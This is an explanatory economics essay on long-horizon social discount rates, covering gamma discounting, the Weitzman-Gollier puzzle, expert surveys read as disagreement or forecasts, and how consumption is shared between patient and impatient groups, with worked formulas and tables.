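| 400 | 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.051 | 0.001 |

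The error reverses one of their findings. Dong and colleagues report that allowing for people at zero lowers the social cost of carbon from $22.60 to $20.90 per tonne of carbon. They attribute this to the other 95%, whose rates start higher and fall more slowly than those of the single gamma curve fitted to everyone. With the correct average, the discount factor exceeds that single curve's factor from about year 12, and is about twice as large by year 100. Most of the damage from a tonne emitted today comes after year 12, so allowing for the people at zero should raise the social cost of carbon. The size of the increase would depend heavily on how many centuries the model covers, because the factor never drops below 0.05. The error does not affect their headline estimate, which they compute from each respondent's own preferences without using the formula.

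### Why average discount factors?

These results all depend on the planner's decision to average discount factors, which the algebra does not require. A planner who averages the rates themselves gets 4.03% at every horizon and values the $1 million at 10 cents. A planner who uses the median reply in Weitzman's survey, 3%, also gets a constant rate, but values the $1 million at about $6. Freeman and Groom note Heal's point that several plausible voting rules, including majority voting, would select the median. They also note that Weitzman never fully explained his own choice.

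A planner could also average growth factors, exp(rt), which measure how much a dollar invested today will be worth later. A project must then return at least as much as that investment would on average. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, show that the combined rate then rises towards the highest rate in the mixture. For the pair at 1% and 7%, it reaches 6.3% at 100 years and 6.8% at 400. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the average growth factor is infinite from year β onwards, so with the fitted parameters no finite benefit more than 63 years away would justify any cost today.

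Each of the two economists had originally defended one of these averages, and they acknowledge that neither had argued for it rigorously. Their joint paper derives a falling rate from a model of optimal consumption, with weights that generally differ from the raw probabilities. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, later showed that no social preference within the standard discounted expected utility framework supports Weitzman's original rule in general.

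## Does it matter whether the spread is disagreement or uncertainty?

How fast the combined rate falls depends on whether the replies are ethical judgements or forecasts, and economists could have read Weitzman's question either way. The words "interest rate" suggested a forecast of market returns, while the mention of climate change suggested an ethical judgement.

### Two readings of the same survey

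If the 2,160 replies were ethical judgements, the number of respondents would not enter the calculation, so a representative sample of 200 economists would give about the same schedule of discount rates as one of 2,000.

Averaging the experts' discount factors still needs a justification. Freeman and Groom take one from a model by Jouini, Marin and Napp, in which the experts trade in an imagined market. All of them have logarithmic utility (η = 1), and the impatient ones buy more consumption early on. In the resulting social rate, each expert's discount factor is weighted in proportion to their initial wealth times their ρ. The weights are equal only if an expert with a ρ of 1% starts with four times the wealth of one with a ρ of 4%. Freeman and Groom conclude that gamma discounting is defensible on the ethical reading, but contentious.

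Now suppose the economists were forecasting the average risk-free interest rate from today to year H. The planner can combine the forecasts as follows:

1. Each forecast equals the true rate plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ².
2. When the planner averages n forecasts, the errors partly cancel. The mean forecast, r̄, has an error variance of only σ²/n.
3. For large n, the planner's beliefs about the true rate are approximately normal, with mean r̄ and variance σ²/n.
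4. The average of exp(-Hx) over a normal distribution with mean m and variance v is exp(-Hm + H²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by -H gives the combined rate:

R(H) = r̄ - ½·(σ²/n)·H

The relevant uncertainty here is the standard error, σ/√n, rather than the standard deviation of the replies. With Weitzman's mean of 3.96%, standard deviation of 2.94% and 2,160 replies, the rate at 400 years is still 3.95%.

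Outliers also have very different effects under the two readings. In *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, Freeman and Groom (2016) average the discount factors of the raw replies and find that one economist's answer of -3% makes R(H) negative beyond about 256 years. A payment of $1 million in 400 years is then worth $76.8 million today. If the replies are forecasts, the same answer lowers the mean by only about 0.003 percentage points.

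Freeman and Groom made an earlier version of the argument in *Gamma Discounting and the Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They observed that gamma discounting treats each forecaster as either right or wrong. Given forecasts of 1% and 7%, it assumes that the true rate is one or the other. A planner who expects both forecasters to be somewhat wrong would guess about 4%.

### How many independent experts?

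Economists read the same journals and study the same historical returns, so their errors are not independent. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Freeman and Groom therefore replace n with N, the effective number of independent experts. Weitzman did not ask respondents how they reached their answers, so nobody can estimate N from the survey. Freeman and Groom instead try values from 1,000 down to 12.

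Under gamma discounting, the 30-year rate is 82% of the short-term rate and the 400-year rate is 32% of it. With N = 12, the figures are 97% and 72%. With N = 1,000, the schedule is essentially flat.

Reducing more than 2,000 economists to a dozen implies an average correlation of only about 8% between the errors of any two of them, so it allows for less shared error than it may seem to. For a large group, N is roughly one divided by the average correlation, so if that correlation were a third, N would be about 3. With the mean and spread of Freeman and Groom's fitted gamma distribution, the formula would then give a rate of about 3% at 100 years, compared with 3.8% for N = 12 and 2.4% under gamma discounting.

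A correlation that high is plausible because some errors are common to everyone. A war or a new technology that changes returns for decades would make nearly all forecasts wrong in the same direction, and asking more people would not correct the error. The spread of replies does not measure this shared uncertainty either, since two thousand economists could all answer 3% and all be wrong. Freeman and Groom show that disagreement between forecasters is weak evidence for a steeply falling rate, but the future interest rate may be highly uncertain for other reasons.

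Many replies probably mix ethics with forecasts, since even a purely ethical application of the Ramsey rule needs a growth rate. Suppose two experts both take η = 1. One chooses ρ = 0 and expects 1% growth, for a discount rate of 1%. The other chooses ρ = 3% and expects 3% growth, for a rate of 6%. If the planner averages the discount factors from these replies, the rate at 100 years is 1.7%. If the planner first pools the growth forecasts at 2%, the experts' rates become 2% and 5%, and the combined rate at 100 years is 2.6%. Freeman and Groom recommend separating the two components like this, which makes the discount rate fall less as the horizon lengthens, even when the underlying dispute is ethical.

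### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

When the interest rate is uncertain, a planner must also decide at which date to compare costs and benefits. Suppose a project costs $1 now and is certain to pay $100 in 100 years. The interest rate will be either 1% or 7% for the whole century, with equal probability, and the planner must choose whether to fund the project before finding out which.

| | Rate is 1% | Rate is 7% | Average |
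|---|---|---|---|
| Value today of the $100 | $36.79 | $0.09 | $18.44 |
| Net gain in today's dollars | $35.79 | -$0.91 | $17.44 |
| What $1 invested elsewhere would become | $2.72 | $1,097 | $550 |
| Net gain in year-100 dollars | $97 | -$997 | -$450 |

Under Weitzman's rule, the planner averages present values and accepts the project. Under the rule Gollier proposed in 2004, the planner averages future values, which makes the discount rate rise with the horizon, and rejects the project. In both cases the project is good if the rate is low and bad if it is high, but the sizes of the gain and the loss depend on the date at which the planner measures them. Gollier quotes his own early verdict on the two rules: "I believe that we are both wrong, because our criteria are arbitrary".

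Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, points out that Weitzman's and Gollier's rules calculate different things. Weitzman's gives the average amount people must invest to be sure of $1 later if they learn the return before investing. Gollier's gives the amount they must invest to get $1 later on average if they learn the return only afterwards.

Neither rule accounts for how much the dollars matter to the people who gain or lose them. If investments return 7% for a century, people will probably be very rich by the end, and losing $997 will hurt them much less than the table suggests. Gollier and Weitzman resolve the puzzle by weighting each outcome by marginal utility. They assume the true rate becomes known immediately after the decision and then never changes.

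Let M_i(t) be the welfare value, judged from today, of an extra dollar at date t if the rate turns out to be r_i, and let p_i be the probability of that rate. The argument has three steps:

1. People who plan their consumption optimally cannot gain by moving a dollar between dates, so M_i(0) = exp(r_i t)·M_i(t).
2. A project with cost C today and benefit B at date t raises expected welfare if B·Σ p_i·M_i(t) exceeds C·Σ p_i·M_i(0).
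3. The planner can use step 1 to eliminate either M_i(t) or M_i(0). The first choice leaves an average of discount factors with weights proportional to p_i·M_i(0). The second leaves an average of growth factors with weights proportional to p_i·M_i(t). Both come from the same inequality, so they give the same answer.

In the example, if utility is logarithmic, people consume the same amount today whatever the rate, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes them richer, and the two effects cancel. An extra dollar today therefore has the same value in both cases, so the weights on the discount factors stay at one half and Weitzman's original rule is exactly right. The weights on the growth factors change to 99.75% for the 1% case and 0.25% for the 7% case, which lowers the average growth factor from 550 to 5.42. This is one divided by Weitzman's average discount factor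 of 0.184, so under both methods a project must pay at least $5.42 per dollar invested.

The weights change with other utility functions, but the rate still falls towards its lowest possible value. Buchholz objects that adjusting the probabilities is ad hoc. This criticism seems too strong, since the weights follow from maximising expected welfare. The assumption that people learn the permanent rate overnight is easier to doubt.

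### Adding risk to gamma discounting

Weitzman applied the same idea to a gamma distribution of returns on capital. In this model, ρ is zero and people choose their consumption after learning the return. A low return makes them save heavily for later generations, so their consumption today is proportional to the return. If the return is 0.4% rather than 6%, they consume one fifteenth as much. With η = 3, an extra dollar is then worth 15³, or 3,375, times as much to them.

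Weighting the gamma density by marginal utility multiplies it by r^(-η), which gives another gamma density with shape α - η. The discount factor becomes (β/(β+t))^(α-η). Weitzman's main example has a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%, so α = 4 and β is about 67. With η = 3, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.015t).

| Years ahead | Factor at a constant 6% | Gamma, unadjusted | Gamma, risk-adjusted |
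|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.000006 | 0.0039 | 0.25 |

At 100 years, the adjustment lowers the average rate from 3.7% to 0.9%. Weitzman attributes this to a "fear factor". The chance of a return below 1% is only about one in 200, but the marginal-utility weights raise its share of the calculation to almost a half. (Weitzman's table puts the share at 55%, but the formula gives 49%.)

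In the Ramsey rule with a given growth rate, a higher η raises the discount rate. Here the return is given and growth adjusts to it, so a higher η lowers the long-run rate by putting more weight on the worst outcomes. At 200 years, the discount factor rises from 0.125 with η = 2.5 to 0.5 with η = 3.5. With η = 4, the planner does not discount at all, although capital returns 6% on average.

Such results are hard to take literally. Even for next year, the adjusted rate is about 1.5%, because the model assumes that a permanent shock happens overnight. Weitzman calls that assumption "very extreme" and expects a weaker effect when people have to wait to learn the return.

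### Gollier's objection

Gollier asks what happens when people learn about growth gradually, in an economy where they cannot store anything and consume each year's harvest. In a two-period version, r_1 is the known interest rate for the first period, r_2 is the uncertain rate for the second, and c_1 is consumption when the second period begins. The efficient average rate R then satisfies

exp(-2R) = exp(-r_1)·E[(u′(c_1)/E[u′(c_1)])·exp(-r_2)]

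where E means the expected value. Weitzman's original rule leaves out the ratio of marginal utilities. The omission is harmless if c_1 is certain or unrelated to r_2. But if shocks to growth persist, a bad first period brings both low consumption and low interest rates. A safe payment due later then has a high present value just when people are poor. It provides insurance, which the simple rule does not count, so the simple rule gives a discount rate that is too high. This is why Gollier calls gamma discounters short-termist.

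In one of his examples, people estimate the unknown mean of annual growth from experience. For a safe benefit 100 years away, the simple rule gives a rate of 2.51%, while the efficient rate is 1.68%, so the rule undervalues the benefit by more than half. If high consumption tended to come with low interest rates instead, the rule's rate would be too low.

Assuming risk neutrality does not justify the simple rule in this model, because η would then be zero, the Ramsey rule would fix the interest rate at ρ, and there would be no uncertain rate to average. For any standard utility function, Gollier can find an economy in which the simple rule is wrong. He still judges that Weitzman was "mostly right, but for the wrong reasons", and favours a falling rate when growth shocks persist.

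### Differences in values between groups

Discount factors are averaged in the same way whether the rates reflect uncertainty or disagreement between groups, but the weights need a different justification. When the interest rate is uncertain, only one of the possible rates will turn out to be true, and each rate's weight depends on its probability and on how much people would need an extra dollar if it occurred. When groups differ in ρ, each rate correctly describes someone's preferences, so no later discovery will eliminate any of them. A survey can estimate how many people hold each view, but the planner has to judge how much weight to give each group's welfare.

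A difference in values alone does not create the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle. Suppose Anna's ρ is 1%, Ben's is 7%, and everyone knows that investments return 4%. A dollar invested today grows to about $55 in a century, however much Anna and Ben discount the future. No investment grows by the average of exp(1) and exp(7), so there is no future-value argument for a social rate that rises towards Ben's.

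The arguments from risk do not apply to disagreement between groups either. Weitzman's adjusted rate is low because everyone would be poor if returns were low, and Gollier's is low because safe benefits protect people against long periods of weak growth. Impatience in half the population does not by itself make future consumption riskier. Gollier's finding that the simple rule gives too high a rate is therefore no reason to give patient groups more weight. It does not refute averaging across groups either, since he treats the aggregation of preferences as a separate problem. A planner has to solve that problem by deciding how much each group consumes, and when.

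## How should a planner share consumption between patient and impatient groups?

When each group consumes its own share of output, a planner can give impatient groups more early on and patient groups more later. Gollier and Zeckhauser worked out which of these plans are efficient and which single rate of impatience would lead to the same choices. Under common assumptions, that rate falls over time towards the lowest ρ in the population because the patient groups come to consume nearly everything. The low long-run rate therefore comes with a very unequal distribution of consumption.

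### The rule for an efficient plan

Suppose people cannot store anything, so the planner has a given total C(t) to divide among the groups at each date. The planner chooses each group's share to maximise the weighted sum of the groups' lifetime welfare. The pure rates ρ_i and welfare weights w_i are as before, and each group may have its own utility function u_i.

The solution depends on how willing each group is to let its consumption vary over time. Gollier and Zeckhauser measure this by the group's tolerance for consumption fluctuations, T_i = -u_i′(c_i)/u_i″(c_i). With a constant η, T_i equals c_i/η, so tolerance is proportional to consumption and falls as η rises.

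The group rate follows in four steps:

1. In an efficient plan, the planner cannot gain by moving a little consumption from one group to another at the same date. The value w_i·exp(-ρ_i t)·u_i′(c_i) must therefore be the same for every group. Call it λ(t).
2. Let ρ*(t) be the proportional speed at which λ(t) falls when total consumption is constant. This is the rate of impatience of the representative agent.
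3. Taking logarithms in step 1 and differentiating gives the speed at which each group's consumption changes: dc_i/dt = T_i·(ρ*(t) - ρ_i).
4. These changes must sum to zero, because the total is constant. Solving for the group rate gives

ρ*(t) = Σ T_i·ρ_i / Σ T_i

The combined discount rate is an average of each group's rate, ρ, weighted by tolerance. By step 3, a group's consumption rises while its ρ is below this average and falls once its ρ is above it.

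Tolerance for fluctuations matters because postponing consumption affects only the people who postpone it. Gollier and Zeckhauser imagine a patient person who insists on perfectly level consumption and an impatient person who does not mind fluctuations. The impatient person absorbs every change in total consumption, so the group's discount rate equals that person's rate, however patient the other is.

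### Two groups at 1% and 5%

In this example, two groups have equal size and equal welfare weights. The patient group has a ρ of 1%, the impatient group has a ρ of 5%, and both have η = 2. By step 1, the ratio of the patient group's consumption to the impatient group's is exp((0.05 - 0.01)t/2), or exp(0.02t). Tolerance is proportional to consumption, so each group's share of consumption is also its weight in the group rate.

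| Years ahead | Patient group's share | Impatient group's share | Group rate, ρ*(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 73% | 27% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | 1.1% |

A higher η slows this shift because both groups want smoother consumption. After a century, the patient group has 98% of consumption with η = 1, but only 73% with η = 4. When η = 1, the group rate exactly equals the rate given by averaging the two discount factors.

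Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010), in *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, give the general relation for groups with a common η. If s_i is group i's share of consumption at the start, the combined discount factor for a constant total is

D(t) = [Σ s_i·exp(-ρ_i t/η)]^η

For the two groups above, the discount factor at 100 years is 0.12, compared with 0.19 under a simple average of the groups' discount factors. Averaging therefore gives the distant future too much weight in this setting whenever η is above 1.

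The rate in the table applies to welfare. If total consumption grows by 2% a year, the consumption discount rate is ρ*(t) + ηg, which starts at 7% and is still about 5.1% after 200 years. The patient group's growing share removes most of the difference in ρ but does not affect the 4 percentage points that come from growth.

### When the group rate falls, and when it does not

Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that ρ*(t) falls over time if everyone has a constant ρ and a tolerance that increases with consumption. As step 3 shows, patient people's consumption rises, which raises their tolerance and so their weight in the average. If everyone has the same constant η, ρ*(t) falls at a rate equal to the variance of the individual rates, weighted by consumption shares, divided by η. In the two-group example, ρ*(t) initially falls by 0.02 percentage points a year.

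The assumption that tolerance increases with consumption is mild. It is equivalent to assuming that richer people worry less about gaining or losing a given sum, which most economists accept. But the result depends on it. If tolerance did not change with consumption, the weights and the group rate would stay constant as long as every group still consumed something. If tolerance decreased with consumption, the group rate would rise.

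In an extreme case, the group discount rate falls in a single step. Suppose everyone needs a minimum amount to live and is indifferent to fluctuations above it. The planner then gives the whole surplus to the impatient group at first and to the patient group afterwards, while the other group receives bare subsistence. When the surplus switches groups, the group rate drops from the higher ρ to the lower one. In the same paper, two people with ρ of 20% and 5% and η = 0.1 come close to this pattern, and the drop occurs after about nine years.

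Differences in η can also make the group rate depend on how rich the society is. In another example, the patient person has a ρ of 5% and η = 1, while the impatient one has a ρ of 20% and η = 10. The patient person tolerates fluctuations in consumption far better and takes most of any extra consumption. With equal welfare weights, doubling total consumption from 1 to 2 units lowers the starting group rate from about 10% to 6.4%. A rich society may therefore behave more patiently than a poor one even if no individual's ρ changes.

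### Projects whose benefits people cannot trade

So far, the planner has been free to decide who consumes what at every date. In *Properties of the Social Discount Rate in a Benthamite Framework*, Nocetti, Jouini and Napp (2008) study a planner with less freedom, who adds up what each person would pay today for a fixed share of a project's benefits. They imagine a project that pays $100 each to two people in 50 years. One person discounts at 1% a year and values the payment at about $61 today. The other discounts at 10% and values it at 67 cents, so the project is worth about $61 in total. An official who discounted the whole $200 at the average rate of 5.5% would value it at $12.80.

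When consumption shares are fixed, the planner averages discount factors whatever the value of η. Nocetti and colleagues therefore find that, for any bounded spread of constant rates, the social discount rate falls towards the lowest one, as it does in Weitzman.

The disagreement between Patience and Impatience is also a sign that their consumption is not efficient. Step 1 above implies that in an efficient plan everyone puts the same value on an extra dollar in 50 years, relative to a dollar now. Patience and Impatience could both gain if Patience bought Impatience's $100 for one dollar today. Averaging discount factors therefore suits benefits that people cannot sell or borrow against, such as flood protection.

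A more varied population does not always have a lower rate. Nocetti, writing alone, stated in an earlier version of the paper that the combined rate falls whenever the whole distribution shifts towards lower rates. Jouini and Napp pointed out that this is not always true, and the three then published a corrected version together, according to Management Science's *Statement from the Editor Regarding "Properties of the Social Discount Rate"*.

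The long-run forward rate can rise when one group becomes more patient. Suppose half the population discounts at 1% and half at 10%, and the impatient half then switches to 5%. The present value of a benefit in 50 years increases, as expected, but the forward rate at year 50 rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. People who discount at 10% have almost no influence on the rate at that horizon, whereas people who discount at 5% still have enough to raise it further above 1%.

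The corrected version uses stricter conditions. One requires that the ratio of new to old population shares never increase with the discount rate. The example violates this condition because nobody discounted at 5% before. Another condition covers changes that widen the spread of discount rates around the same mean. For example, if 80% of a population discounts at 4%, 10% at 2% and 10% at 6%, the forward rate at year 100 is 3.1%. If the population is instead split equally among those three rates, the forward rate falls to 2.3%.

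Some investments also have to happen at the same date for everyone. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million plus a year's earnings, and each would then earn $6 million a year. Alice gives each year two thirds as much weight as the year before, and Bob gives it one third as much. Alice would expand at once, and Bob never would. If they must split all costs and earnings equally, the sum of their welfare is highest when they wait two years before expanding.

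Alice and Bob could do better with separate shares. Alice could cover the whole cost of expanding immediately, continue to pay Bob $3 million a year and keep the rest. She would need $5 million up front. In present-value terms, Bob would lose nothing and Alice would have $13 million rather than $9 million. The total would be $17.5 million, compared with $14.1 million under the best plan with equal halves. Bahmani and colleagues cite a related 1999 finding by Lehrer and Pauzner that patient players in repeated games can in effect subsidise impatient ones early on, which widens the range of outcomes the players can sustain.

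### Sharing a resource that grows

Most societies can store and invest. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) let the groups consume from a common stock S, such as a forest, a fishery or a national stock of capital. The stock grows by F(S) a year, minus what the groups consume. Its marginal growth, F′(S), is the extra growth from leaving one more unit in the stock, and it falls as the stock gets larger.

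The planner now also chooses the total. The condition in step 1 still holds, and λ(t) must fall at the rate F′(S), because otherwise the planner could gain by leaving a little more or a little less in the stock. Each group's consumption then changes at the speed

dc_i/dt = T_i·(F′(S) - ρ_i)

A group's consumption rises as long as the marginal growth of the stock, F′(S), exceeds the group's discount rate, ρ. If the stock starts small, F′(S) is high and everyone's consumption can rise at first. As the stock grows, F′(S) falls below the ρ of the most impatient group, then of the next, and each group's consumption starts to decline in turn.

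In the long run, only the most patient group can have positive consumption. If the stock has stopped changing, F′(S) is constant. Any group with a ρ below F′(S) would want its consumption to grow forever, which a constant stock cannot support, while the consumption of any group with a higher ρ shrinks towards zero. So in the only possible steady state, F′(S) equals the lowest ρ and the most patient group consumes all of F(S). Robert Becker found a similar result for market economies in 1980.

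Heal and Millner illustrate their model with F(S) = S^0.3 - 0.1S and two groups with discount rates of 2% and 4%. Their function implies that the stock settles at about 3.7 units, the same level the patient group would choose on its own. The impatient group on its own would stop at about 3.0. The larger stock yields only about 2% more consumption in the long run, and the impatient group gets none of it.

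The steady state exists only if F′(S) eventually drops to the lowest ρ. If new technology keeps the return on investment at 6%, for example, then with η = 2 the consumption of a group at 1% grows by 2.5% a year and that of a group at 5% by 0.5%. The impatient group's share still shrinks to about 2% after 200 years, but its members consume 2.7 times as much as at the start. With a constant return of 4%, their consumption would shrink by 0.5% a year. An impatient group therefore becomes destitute only if the return stays below its own ρ, and otherwise merely falls behind.

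### Two kinds of representative agent

When the planner also chooses total consumption, Heal and Millner distinguish two kinds of imagined agent that can represent the group. A welfare-equivalent agent gets the same welfare from any total as the groups get when they divide it efficiently. This is Gollier and Zeckhauser's representative agent, who discounts at the tolerance-weighted rate. A policy-equivalent agent only has to choose the same path of total consumption as the planner. Many agents can meet this weaker condition.

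Let ρ_V and T_V be the rate and tolerance of the welfare-equivalent agent, and ρ_R and T_R those of a policy-equivalent one. Along the planner's path they satisfy

ρ_R = (1 - X)·F′(S) + X·ρ_V, where X = T_V/T_R

When all groups share a constant η, an agent with that η has X = 1, and the welfare-equivalent and policy-equivalent rates are equal. Otherwise they can differ widely. In Heal and Millner's numerical example, everyone's tolerance is the square of their consumption, and the stock starts at 2 units. The two groups begin with equal consumption, so the welfare-equivalent rate is 3%. A single agent with the same utility function who consumed the total would have twice the groups' combined tolerance, which makes X one half. Marginal growth is about 8.5%, so the policy-equivalent rate starts at about 5.7%, higher than the ρ of either group.

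An agent with so much tolerance would postpone more consumption than the planner does, so it needs a higher ρ to choose the planner's path. The high rate does not mean that anyone has become less patient. Estimating a society's ρ from its total saving, without allowing for how people share consumption, could lead to a large error.

Cost-benefit analysis of small projects gives the same result whichever agent an economist picks, because every such agent has the same consumption discount rate, F′(S), along the planner's path. In the long run, their utility discount rates, ρ, also converge to the lowest rate in the population.

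### Gamma-distributed rates

For a continuous range of ρ, Heal and Millner derive a simple formula. They give the people with each value of ρ a welfare weight w(ρ) that follows a gamma distribution. With a common constant η, step 1 makes consumption proportional to

[w(ρ)·exp(-ρt)]^(1/η), which is proportional to ρ^((α-1)/η)·exp(-(β+t)ρ/η)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape (α-1)/η + 1 and rate (β+t)/η. Its mean is the group rate:

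ρ*(t) = (α - 1 + η)/(β + t)

With η = 1, this is Weitzman's α/(β + t). If α - 1 + η is zero or negative, the group rate is zero.

The gamma curve here describes how much weight the planner gives to each type of person, with one consumer per type, and not how many people are of each type, although Heal and Millner speak of gamma-distributed time preferences. This matters because a consumer with weight w gets consumption proportional to w^(1/η), not to w. Suppose 99 people are impatient and one is patient, the planner weights everyone equally, and η = 2. At the start, the patient person gets 1% of the total. If the planner instead treats the population as two consumers with weights of 99 and 1, the ratio of their consumption is √99, or about 10, and the patient person gets 9%.

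For a survey that counts people, the natural assumption is a gamma distribution of headcounts with equal welfare weights. The formula for that case is a new calculation and not one of Heal and Millner's results. The total consumption of people with rate ρ is proportional to their number times exp(-ρt/η), or to

ρ^(α-1)·exp(-(β + t/η)ρ)

This is a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β + t/η. Its mean gives the group rate:

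ρ*(t) = α/(β + t/η) = αη/(βη + t)

When α = 1, this matches Gollier and Zeckhauser's formula for exponentially distributed rates if the welfare weights in their formula are equal.

The table compares the two formulas for η = 2 and a mean and standard deviation of 2%, which imply α = 1 and β = 50. The last column shows ordinary gamma discounting.

| Years ahead | Gamma welfare weights | Gamma headcounts, equal weights | Gamma discounting |
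|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 1.33% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.33% | 1% | 0.67% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 0.67% | 0.4% |

All three rates tend to zero, but they differ enough before then to give very different weights to welfare 200 years away. The weight is 0.04 with gamma welfare weights, 0.11 with gamma headcounts and 0.20 under gamma discounting, compared with 0.018 at a constant 2% rate.

Gamma welfare weights also have the odd effect that more disagreement can raise the group rate in the early decades. Heal and Millner's rate starts at μ + (η - 1)σ²/μ, where μ is the mean and σ² is the variance. With a mean of 2% and η = 2, it starts at 2.5% if the standard deviation is 1%, at 4% if it is 2% and at 6.5% if it is 3%. All three rates equal 2% after (η - 1)/μ years, which is 50 years in this example. After that, more spread means a lower rate.

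The cause is again the exponent 1/η. With η = 2, a type with a hundredth of another's welfare weight still gets a tenth as much consumption at the start. This favours types with little weight, and in a gamma distribution most of those are in the long tail of high discount rates. A wider spread lengthens that tail, so the very impatient consume more at first. With gamma headcounts and equal weights, everyone consumes the same amount at the start, so the group rate starts at the mean whatever the spread, and more disagreement can only lower later rates.

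### Who gains from trading early for late consumption?

In the example with groups at 1% and 5%, equal welfare weights leave the impatient group worse off than a permanent equal split would, even though equal weights might seem fair. The impatient group gets half of total consumption on the first day and less than half afterwards. The planner's sum favours the patient group because a steady stream of one unit of welfare a year, discounted at rate ρ, adds up to 1/ρ, which is 100 for the group at 1% and 20 for the group at 5%.

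Weights proportional to ρ cancel this advantage. Gollier and Zeckhauser use such weights in several examples, and the market model of Jouini and colleagues has the same weights when η = 1 and everyone starts with equal wealth. The next table compares the plans when total consumption is constant and η = 2. It expresses each gain or loss as the permanent percentage change in consumption that would have the same effect on the group's lifetime welfare.

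| Plan | Patient group's share at the start | Patient group | Impatient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares at all dates | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal welfare weights | 50% | +50% | -25% |
| Weights proportional to ρ | 31% | +15% | +15% |

If the planner weights each group in proportion to its ρ, the impatient group starts with 69% of total consumption. The two groups consume equal amounts after about 40 years, and the impatient group's share falls to 23% after 100 years and 4% after 200. Both groups prefer this plan to equal shares, as they would under any weights that count the impatient group between about 2.8 and 9 times as heavily as the patient one.

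People with ordinary lifespans would not live to see most of this, so the model has to treat each group as a family line that continues indefinitely. It evaluates the trade using the ρ of the members alive at the start. Under the plan with weights proportional to ρ, the impatient family's consumption after year 100 contributes only about 2.5% of its total discounted welfare. Its members alive in year 200 consume less than a tenth of what they would under equal shares, in exchange for higher consumption by their ancestors. People may be entitled to consume more when young and less when old, but it is much harder to justify letting them consume more at their descendants' expense.

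When there are many groups, even moderately patient ones eventually lose consumption to more patient ones. Gollier and Zeckhauser consider exponentially distributed rates with a mean of 5%, weights proportional to ρ and η = 2. The group rate after t years is then 3/(40 + t), starting at 7.5%. For someone with a ρ of 5%, consumption rises for 20 years and then declines. For someone with a ρ of 2%, it peaks after 110 years. Since the distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, everyone with a positive ρ eventually loses consumption to someone more patient.

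Pakhnin concludes that Pareto efficiency is "problematic" when people differ in patience. In models without growth, even a tiny difference means that the less patient "eventually starve to death". A subsistence minimum would prevent this but leave everyone except the most patient at that minimum.

The low long-run social discount rate ρ*(t) therefore partly reflects who will be consuming. Gollier and Zeckhauser explain that a planner should use a low rate for distant projects because the patient group will own most of the distant benefits. If the impatient group kept half of all consumption, the low rate would need a different justification.

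### Would the groups keep to the plan?

A planner who started over in year 100 with the original equal weights would again divide consumption equally. The impatient group's share would jump from 12% to 50%, and the patient group would lose the late consumption it had been waiting for.

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2016) shows that the original plan remains optimal if the planner updates the welfare weights each year, multiplying each group's weight by that group's discount factor for the year and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. In the two-group example, equal weights become 98% and 2% after 100 years. With η = 2, those weights give the same consumption shares as the original plan, 88% and 12%.

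Heal and Millner offer a different defence. Suppose the groups agree on an efficient plan at the start and can later change it only unanimously. The plan is then renegotiation-proof, because any revision that helped one group without hurting another would already have been an improvement when they made the plan. Any later change would therefore hurt at least one group, which could veto it.

The unanimity rule protects patient groups from losing what the planner promised them, but it protects any efficient plan equally well, including one that gives almost everything to a single group from the start. Members of the impatient group in year 200 can veto changes, but they had no say in the original plan. Renegotiation-proofness is a reason to expect the plan to last if the rule holds, but it is weak evidence about whether the plan is fair.

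Pakhnin describes an alternative that Drugeon and Wigniolle studied, in which the planner cannot bind later planners and takes into account what they will do. If the two groups have the same utility function and equal weights, they consume equal amounts at every date, and the spread of discount rates affects only how much society saves. This avoids the extreme inequality but is less efficient. In the constant-total example, each group could have the equivalent of 15% more consumption under the plan with weights proportional to ρ.

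### Adding weight for the worst-off group

A planner could also make distribution part of the objective. Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi (2023), in *Discounting under inequality and lobbyists disagreement*, combine unequal political influence with extra concern for the worst-off group. At each date their planner divides a total w so as to maximise

(1 - θ)·Σ y_i·U_i + θ·min(U_1, …, U_n)

Here y_i is the influence of group i, which comes from its wealth, and U_i is its utility at that date, discounted at its own ρ_i. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the extra weight on the lowest utility. Group 1 has the least influence and the highest ρ, and group n has the most influence and the lowest ρ.

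They state that over time group 1's consumption tends to zero and every other group's tends to w. This is impossible with three or more groups, because the shares must add up to w. In their own formula, the share of every group except the most patient includes a term for a more patient group. That term grows without bound and drives the share to zero. Only the consumption of group n, the most patient, tends to w, as in Heal and Millner's steady state.

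The formulas also give the extra weight θ to group 1 at all times, even when it is not the worst off. Suppose two groups have influence of 0.3 and 0.7, θ is one half and η is 1. At the start, the formula allocates 65% of consumption to group 1, which leaves group 2 worse off. The true maximum is an equal split, because the extra weight would switch to group 2 as soon as group 1 moved ahead. In one of the paper's charts, the supposedly worst-off group likewise consumes more than most of the others.

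Their main conclusion, that concern for equality lowers the discount rate, rests on an example in which group 1 has the most influence and the lowest ρ, the reverse of the order they set out earlier. Giving more to the most patient group naturally lowers an average rate weighted by consumption. They also report that the rate in this example rises over time, but their formulas for the shares imply that it falls.

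With η = 2, discounting the utilities before taking the minimum also makes the more patient of two groups with equal consumption appear worse off. Utility is -1/c, and discounting moves this negative number closer to zero, especially for the less patient group. The bonus therefore goes to the more patient group, which needs it less.

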